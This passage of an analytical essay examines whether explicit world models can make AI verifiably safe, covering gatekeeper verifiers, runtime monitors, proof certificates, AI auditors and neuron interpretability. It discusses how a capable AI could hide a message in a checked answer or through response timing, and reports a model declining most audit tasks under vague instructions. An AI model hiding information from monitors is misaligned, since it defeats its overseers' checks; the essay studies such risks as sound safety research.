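A Bayesian network that specialists had checked entirely would be at Level 3, the only grade that requires people to read the whole model. The definition does not specify what a full audit involves or how many errors it may miss. Nathwani spent a "painful" eight hours on Pathfinder's merged graph and covered only the independences, even though he already knew the model.

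Level 4 ranks higher because a proof from physics would not depend on the experts' attention. The paper also puts hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high, since an engineer can write a model by hand without proving anything about physics.

One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling sensors at Level 5, for instance, while accepting that nobody can model social behaviour so rigorously. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the AI is safe in each case.

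### Three meanings of "auditable"

These texts use "auditable" more broadly than for a model whose errors an outsider can find by inspection. At Level 3, it means that experts read the model. An "auditable proof certificate" is one that a machine can check. The paper also calls standardised tests of an AI auditable, and researchers can similarly test a world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. Each safeguard catches different errors in the pump example:

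| Error | Experts read the model | A machine checks the proof | Researchers test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong step in the proof | Little help | Caught | Little help |
| A pump that fails 3% of the time, not 1% | Caught if they know the pumps | Missed | Caught in maintenance records |
| The missing flood | Caught if they think of floods | Missed | Caught only after many failures |

The last entry depends on how rare the failures are. If the second pump fails 10% of the time when the first has failed, an engineer would need about 3,000 starts, including 30 failures of the first pump, to see three double failures, compared with the 0.3 that the model predicts.

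People do not have to read the proof itself. The highest grade on the paper's scale for verifiers requires a proof short enough for people to follow, but according to a footnote, the grade below is enough for formal proofs. A few hundred lines of code can check a very long proof, so people need to understand only the checker. They cannot rely on the checker in the same way for the world model, because the checker would accept the pump certificate.

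Testing works best on models with a simple structure. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but Worden argues that this gives no information about its other answers. That claim is too strong, because 120 random tests without an error would suggest that fewer than about 2.5% of the answers are wrong, though they could easily miss a few dangerous entries. A program that uses the ordinary rules of multiplication is easier to trust because people can prove that the rules work for every pair of numbers, then test whether the machine follows them.

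### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, wants an AI to learn the world model. His proposed Scientist AI would form theories about the world and answer questions about them without taking actions of its own. Worden describes two main components, a world model made up of hypotheses with probabilities and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. In principle, the answer to a question about danger is a weighted average over theories *T*:

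*P*(harm | action, data) = Σ *P*(*T* | data) × *P*(harm | action, *T*)

Considering every possible theory would take far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore describe training a neural network to sample theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. More training should bring the sample closer to the correct distribution.

In the pump example, suppose the theory that the pumps are independent has a probability of 0.7, and the theory that they can flood together has a probability of 0.3. The average risk is 0.7 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.0011 = 0.00047, just below the limit of 0.0005. Keeping the theories separate shows that under one fairly probable theory, the risk is more than twice the limit, which a cautious operator would want to know. However, if a flood appears in none of the theories, its risk is missing from both the average and the separate estimates.

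People are meant to read the theories, which can take the form of causal models. The paper suggests favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. This would not make the words precise, since an imprecise term like ASIA's "smoking" could be translated both ways unchanged. The neural network that proposes and weighs the theories remains opaque, so a reader could see that the flood theory has a probability of 0.3 but not why. The paper places this approach at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes further checks.

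Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). According to LawZero's list of papers, its overview starts from the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. LawZero has also published a formal safety case. In announcing it, LawZero argued that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. This argument addresses the fear of hidden goals but not the problem of missing theories, since a perfectly honest system could still approve the pumps if none of its theories included floods.

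Scientist AI was still under development in late 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing commercial models. The guardrail would estimate whether another AI's actions might cause harm and block those that seemed too dangerous. The readable theories would then matter mainly to people investigating why it had allowed or blocked an action.

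### Writing or extracting a model with AI

A language model could also write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is computer code that includes uncertain quantities. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be readable by default if the language model has learned from human-written code. They consider predictive accuracy the main difficulty. The world model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it.

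Researchers could also extract knowledge that a neural network has acquired and turn it into ordinary code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with the network's intelligence. If so, more capable systems might be easier to control. Tegmark also has networks write new programs with proofs, a method he calls vericoding. In November 2025 it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Newer models probably do better. But a successful program only meets its specification, which may be based on a wrong description of the world.

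Dalrymple and colleagues argue for building a separate world model instead of making the AI's own decisions readable. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a model of an environment may be much easier to understand than a skilled agent within it. They say whether this holds in a given field is an empirical question. Chess is a favourable example because people invented the rules and know all of them. The paper names the human body as part of the world model for a future diagnostic AI, but QMR-DT's builders had no complete set of rules for the body.

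### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

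The programme had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it cancelled this part because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

In her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Nora Ammann, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives the total budget as £59 million and invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks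 each system.

Proofs have a good record in software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software follows exact rules, so the world model needed for a proof can be fairly small, consisting largely of assumptions about inputs, hardware and what an attacker can do. Physical and social systems are harder to model, and modelling them remains a longer-term aim. For scientific models of subjects such as epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that checks may need to test for consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

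The new plan also narrows what people have to read. Ammann writes that as machines take over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people must still understand. The programme is funding tools meant to help them do this by identifying hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

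Many critics accept proofs about software but doubt that proofs can extend far beyond it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the landing software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

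Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model would also need data about its initial state. Researchers who mapped one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the map still needed correction by hand.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a testing program that about a million software developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objected that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

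Dalrymple and colleagues argued that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The second argument does not show that people could read such a model, since it might exist only inside a neural network.

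Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a useful model does not have to be exact. It needs to be a "sound overapproximation", meaning that its predictions are all true but leave a lot open. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model does not need complete data about the starting point, so Dickson's demand for a full simulation is often excessive.

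The pump example shows both the benefit and the drawback of this approach. A cautious modeller could say that when the first pump fails, the second fails between 1% and 10% of the time. The highest possible risk is then 11 in 10,000, and the verifier correctly refuses the certificate. But a modeller who knew nothing about how the two failures are connected would have to allow anything up to 100%, which would raise the bound to about 101 in 10,000, as if the second pump did not exist. The modeller has to know quite a lot about the pumps to find a range that is both safe and useful.

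Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which Ammann considers good enough for the purpose. She acknowledges that this model had no certified limit on its error, so it shows that a rough model can be useful without being sound.

Her second safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a safer controller when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. A guarantee and a monitor are compatible if the guarantee covers only the model and the monitor checks the model against reality. But a monitor on the pumps might detect nothing unusual until the room flooded.

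The dispute is clearest over DNA synthesis machines, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole body for years. Hatfield-Dodds points out that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ammann proposes a narrower test of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus would be harmless. The test could also reject some useful gene therapies without compromising safety.

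Her test would make the modelling much easier, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which would not require the sequence to get in by itself. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests in the same comments that machines should make only sequences on an approved list. A biosafety board would decide what belonged on the list, so the verifier would not have to model any biology. This seems the most practical of the three suggestions, largely because the proof would not have to settle the hard scientific question.

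### What a guarantee would cover

Dickson says that supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that a proof can also establish an upper limit, such as a 1% chance that a part will overheat. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. An operator could not fully trust that estimate at any particular moment, because the program might not yet have found an important way for the system to fail.

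He also expects guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann considers short guarantees useful if the system stops or switches to a safe mode whenever the verifier cannot renew them. In one design, the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead and confirms that a simpler backup controller could still take over. This should suit a power grid or a vehicle, provided the backup works, but it is less suitable for an irreversible action such as releasing a virus.

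Another worry is that a clever AI could hide a harmful message or effect in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many useful problems have more than one good answer, so she would also allow a limited choice. Choosing among 1,024 acceptable designs could convey ten bits. A commenter pointed out that the AI's response time might also convey information.

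Critics also doubt that anyone can define safety completely. Ammann replies that a specification can mark certain states as forbidden without describing everything people value. Other AI systems could search the specification for contradictions and surprising consequences. The public can also criticize a written specification, although someone has to notice what it leaves out.

Ammann thinks the approach suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but she does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. Worden, by contrast, argues that a guardrail has to model the social world too, because so much of the harm AI could do depends on how people behave. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite narrow, well-understood fields when asked whether the plan is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when explaining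 why it matters. Ammann's best answer is that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do, even if nobody could verify the AI itself. Limiting damage is a good reason to fund the work, but a more modest goal than guaranteeing that a general AI is safe.

Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Her 2026 programme thesis still lists this as needing further work.

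### How far AI labour can help

Dickson doubts that adding many human-level AIs would quickly solve the modelling problem, because experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping. He thinks any major help would come from superintelligent AI, which would be too late. A commenter on Ammann's reply similarly wrote that most of the plan would work only with AIs so capable that the plan would no longer matter. Byrnes's argument about tyres goes further, because it implies that a hand-written model detailed enough to cover the whole world would be inscrutable however quickly someone wrote it.

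Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, and progress on this has been fast enough that ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning project. Ammann thinks AI can also help with models by drafting parts of them, suggesting corrections and searching the scientific literature for hypotheses. She does not want to automate the work completely, because an AI's mistakes or hidden aims could then enter the world model unnoticed. Human experts would stay in charge of writing the model, which would ideally remain "fully human auditable".

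Hatfield-Dodds was unconvinced by detailed papers and asked for a demonstration. He has bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody will produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and make at least three copies. If someone does, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one.

A lock is small enough for one engineer to inspect. AI could greatly reduce the time needed to write a model of a hospital or an economy, but Ammann's last condition would still require human experts to read the whole model.

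## What the size of past models says about those proposals

Ammann's condition, that human experts can read the whole world model, is where the record of Bayesian networks bears most directly on AI safety. That record suggests an argument against relying on human readers:

1. Apart from teaching examples such as ASIA, the hand-built networks that people inspected had between tens and a few thousand nodes.
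2. Within that range, checking became weaker as the networks grew.
3. A world model that could certify a general AI's actions would be far larger.
4. Human reading therefore cannot be the main safeguard for such a model.

### Which premises rest on measurements

The first premise is a matter of record. ALARM has 37 nodes and QMR-DT has 4,574.

The second has been only partly measured. The amount to check grew from ALARM's 509 parameters to QMR-DT's 45,314, but nobody has measured what share of the errors reviewers find in networks of different sizes. The evidence that they find a smaller share in large networks is a handful of cases. Pratt noticed ASIA's missing arrow by looking at the graph, while QMR-DT's builders noticed a missing arrow in their network only after a wrong diagnosis. The two networks differ in more than size, since ASIA's subject was much easier.

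The third premise is a guess, because nobody has built such a model and its size would depend on how coarsely it could describe the world. If it had a thousand times as many nodes and parameters as QMR-DT, checking its 45 million numbers at a minute each would take about 420 working years. A government could finish that in a year by hiring 420 reviewers. Checking the missing arrows would take far longer, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. QMR-DT has about 10.4 million pairs without an arrow, which would take 97 working years to check at a minute each. The larger model would take 97 million working years. Specialists could dismiss most pairs in large groups, but the check would be feasible only if they could dismiss nearly all of them that way.

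The argument is therefore stronger for omissions than for wrong numbers. It also depends on reviewers having no shortcut, but supporters of explicit models have proposed several.

### Cheap model-building

One reply is that the old networks stayed small because experts' time was scarce. Language models can now do some of the experts' work. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gets a complete graph from a language model with a single query. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) used language models to fill in the probability tables of real-world networks whose graphs were already known. Combining these estimates with data gave better probabilities than data alone, even with many records.

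This is a good reason not to treat the size of past networks as a limit on what people can build. But it doesn't make the finished model any quicker to check, and it may leave no expert to explain the numbers. When one of Pathfinder's numbers looked odd, Heckerman could ask Nathwani what he had meant. A language model will also answer such a question, but its answer may be invented. GPT-5.4, for example, defended a wrong likelihood ratio to Keppens with a plausible but false argument. *ANCHOR* (2026), which builds Bayesian models from factors that a language model proposes, warns that the language model's biases or hallucinated structure can pass into the result.

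Language models can also write world models as ordinary programs. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this as attractive because the language model only writes the code, and a computer then runs it the same way every time, which allows exact repetition and formal checks. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), programs written from a declared set of rules matched those rules exactly over long simulations, without accumulating small errors. However, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that many different programs may fit a small number of observations. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where AI systems wrote programs for three-dimensional scenes, the best coding agents' programs ran nearly every time on most tasks but often failed to produce a physically coherent world.

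*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much harm a small omission can do. Language models wrote programs for the rules of games, and a planner used each program to choose its moves. A program passed the test if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games. One board game had an extra tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule could pass the test and be right about at least 98% of the positions the planner considered. But a planner using such a program scored only 0.40 points a game against one using the complete rules, compared with 0.495 when both used the complete rules.

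If a rule comes up in a share *r* of games, a random sample of *N* games will miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. A sample of 20 games would miss the tiebreak rule 60% of the time, and a sample of 200 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Both samples would almost certainly miss a rule that came up once in 100,000 games. In Aguilar Martín's tests, the language models translated the rules they received into code but did not work out the missing one from examples of play, even with more examples. The flood in the pump room would be just as hard to catch, because it rarely matters in ordinary operation but determines what happens in an accident.

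### Narrow applications

Aguilar Martín found no such problem in small games with fully stated rules. Every program that passed the random test was also correct on the positions the planner reached. This supports a second reply, that many useful systems need only a small world model. A pump system or a mechanical lock might need no more nodes than ALARM, and specialists could read every node.

The reply is right about such cases, and the argument from history doesn't apply to them. But a narrow subject doesn't guarantee a small model. MILDEW deals only with fungicide use on wheat, yet it has about twelve times as many parameters as QMR-DT, which covers internal medicine. To keep the model small, the modeller also has to describe the subject coarsely, and someone has to judge whether that description is good enough.

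The AI's actions have to be narrow too. If an AI can only open and close valves, a model of the cooling system may cover everything it can do. If it can also send messages to the maintenance staff, the model has to cover what they might do in response. Small models are therefore most useful for an AI that has been restricted by other means, and they can't be used to certify the general assistants that most people now use.

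### Checking one module at a time

Mahoney and Laskey divided their military networks into modules for this reason, and doing so can greatly reduce the time needed for checking. If a network had 50,000 nodes in 1,000 modules of 50, checking all 1.25 billion pairs of nodes at a minute per pair would take more than 11,000 working years. Checking only the pairs inside each module would take 11 years. If reviewers could also decide in a minute whether two whole modules affect each other, checking the 499,500 pairs of modules would add less than five years.

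That last minute has to replace 2,500 separate judgements about pairs of nodes, and it is also where the most serious omissions are likely to be. Each pump could have its own module, correct in every detail, and neither module would include the flood.

Another of Aguilar Martín's experiments shows that testing one part of a program can reveal little about another. The program modelled a version of noughts and crosses with hidden information. One part worked out the effect of each move, and another worked out what each player could see. When the instructions left out the rule about hiding, the first part still scored 100%, but the second gave the right view in only 2% of cases. Testing each part separately would have exposed this error. Finding an error in how two parts interact requires testing them together, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to test them all.

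Modules weaken the argument from history considerably, provided that the system being modeled divides into nearly independent pieces. Engineers can sometimes make this true, for example by putting the pumps in separate rooms, but nobody can rearrange a human body or an economy that way.

### Certificates in place of reading

The most ambitious reply is that people need not read what a machine can verify. AI has made this much more plausible. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Specialists at Stanford and MIT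 then studied the proof and wrote an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he believed the proof before he had understood it himself because Lean had certified it and other experts had understood it.

A certificate works even if nobody understands the proof. A month earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation. That proof also had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet.

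Even when a computer has checked a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement says what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such announcements, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The guide also reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a basic result in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the guide's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

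A translation into Lean can also differ from the argument it is supposed to represent. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem it states, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

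Mathematics has some protection against misstatements that world models lack. If Fermat's Last Theorem is misstated so that zero is allowed, it is false, and Lean will never accept a proof of it. For the same reason, Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification was stated correctly. In the pump example, leaving out the flood instead makes the safety claim *easier* to prove, because the verifier would accept the model without the flood and reject the accurate one. A developer who kept revising a model until the proof succeeded could unintentionally select for such omissions.

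Certificates therefore answer the argument from history for proofs of any length, but not for models of the world. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a short statement about polynomials, which are defined without any measurements. A certificate for a hospital's AI would depend on thousands of claims about patients, and Lean cannot check whether any of them is true of real patients.

### AI as the auditor

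If people can't read the whole model, perhaps AI can. No published experiment seems to have asked a language model to find planted errors in a Bayesian network. The nearest evidence is *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on small neural networks.

Liu and Yang's networks predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They had planted an extra relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose only when one laboratory value exceeded a threshold. Astra had to explain what each network computed and write a simpler model of it. A relationship counted as recovered if Astra's model included it in the right direction and with at least half its planted strength. In some runs Astra saw the weights but had no tools, and in others it could run calculations on the network.

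| Weights in the network | Recovered without tools | Recovered with calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 12 of 12 |

When Astra only read the networks, it did worse as they grew, much as people seem to have done, though its difficulties began at a few thousand numbers. With calculations, it recovered all 39 planted relationships and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. Even if all the runs were independent, these counts would be compatible with missing up to 7% of relationships and raising false alarms up to 13% of the time. Keppens had found the same pattern with GPT-5.4 and forensic networks.

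In a test closer to a real audit, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra found the affected group in all six runs that included calculations. Without tools, and with only a basic instruction, it had declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because it had not been told what to compare the network's predictions with. Liu and Yang accept that these objections were mathematically correct, and a more explicit instruction stopped the refusals.

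The objections also show the experiment's main limit. Astra could find that the network gave these women a surprisingly low risk, but it could not tell from the network alone whether the records were wrong or the women really did survive more often. Liu and Yang had planted other relationships on invented laboratory values so that medical knowledge would not help. Pratt's objection to ASIA depended entirely on such knowledge. A language model has read a great deal about smokers and might well have raised that objection, but someone would have to test this on a network that is not already famous.

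Astra did equally well without access to the weights, when it could only enter patients and see the predictions. This is awkward for supporters of explicit models, because it suggests that an AI auditor may not need a readable model. But these networks had at most 20 inputs, and the planted effects were not rare. In a larger system, an auditor who only tried out cases could miss a rare but decisive rule, as happened with the random games. A program's source code or a network's graph would at least show which rules or links it contained.

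A well-designed script matched the other GPT models on the audit, so some of this work may not need a language model. Routine checks for zeros, extreme probabilities and impossible combinations would remove errors like those in Pathfinder. AI auditors could then point out possible omissions for specialists to consider. A language model that wrote the network might miss the same things when auditing it, so the auditor should be a different system or work from different sources.

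### Reading neural networks instead

The argument from history might count less against explicit models if the alternative, neural networks, were worse. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the writer 1a3orn argued that matrices, the huge tables of numbers inside a trained neural network, may be the best option available. 1a3orn gave three reasons. First, every generally intelligent system so far, natural or artificial, has consisted of many simple connected units. Second, matrices are the easiest such systems to study, because researchers can copy and read every number, which they can't do with a brain. Third, most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter, so any model that predicted all human writing as well as GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand.

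The first point concerns systems that act intelligently, and a world model need not be one, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good player. The third is more damaging to the proposals, since an explicit model of the whole world would have to contain the same complicated subject matter. But a model's size also depends on its form. A graph like ASIA's avoids most of the numbers that a single table would need by using independences between variables. Whether the world has enough independences to keep a general model readable is an open question, and 1a3orn's prediction is a reasonable guess.

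Byrnes's 2025 essay led to a forum debate about whether inscrutable AI had been inevitable. One participant argued that systems based on logic and rules had fallen behind in the 1990s and would never catch up, because perception requires weighing huge quantities of numerical evidence. Another replied that a method that performs worse is still available, and that people could agree to use it if the stronger one was likely to kill them. Both could be right, since the first was predicting which method will work best and the second was asking which one people should choose. Bayesian networks also do not fit neatly into a division between logic and matrices, because they weigh numerical evidence but keep their variables separate.

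Since then, neural networks have begun to look less opaque. Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these responses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that researchers could describe a model's computations as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treated each neuron's positive and negative responses as separate "poles". It estimated that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons on its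 most generous measure.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other results point the same way:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used short written descriptions of neurons to predict whether each would respond to a passage, and were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
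- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

These findings weaken the part of the case for explicit models that rests on the old contrast between named nodes and meaningless neurons. They also meet Wentworth's challenge better than most Bayesian networks do, because the researchers tested their labels against what the neurons did.

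Size is a problem here too. A network with a million neurons has two million poles. Reading their descriptions at one a minute would take about 19 working years, and at Cammarata's rates, 40,000 to 80,000 poles would have no good description. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A reader who understood every neuron could still fail to predict what they do together, just as someone who approved every entry in QMR-DT could fail to predict its diagnoses. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is also unknown whether these methods work on the unpublished designs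 of the leading laboratories.

A defender of explicit models could welcome this progress, because if researchers ever named every part of a neural network and recorded how the parts interact, they would have written an explicit model. But people might not be able to read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for formal explanations of neural networks. In *Competing with sampling*, it expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. ARC plans for an algorithm to use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic.

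Such a model would also describe what the AI computes, including its mistakes about the world, so someone would still have to check it against reality. Interpretability researchers do have one clear advantage over people who build models of the world. They can switch off a neuron and rerun the network a million times to test their explanations, while an engineer who models floods may wait decades to observe even a few.

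For now, the neuron findings are more useful for particular investigations than for a complete audit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the task. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to break networks down completely into understandable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates more on monitoring models and tracing the causes of specific unwanted behaviour. QMR-DT's builders also found their missing link by this kind of tracing.
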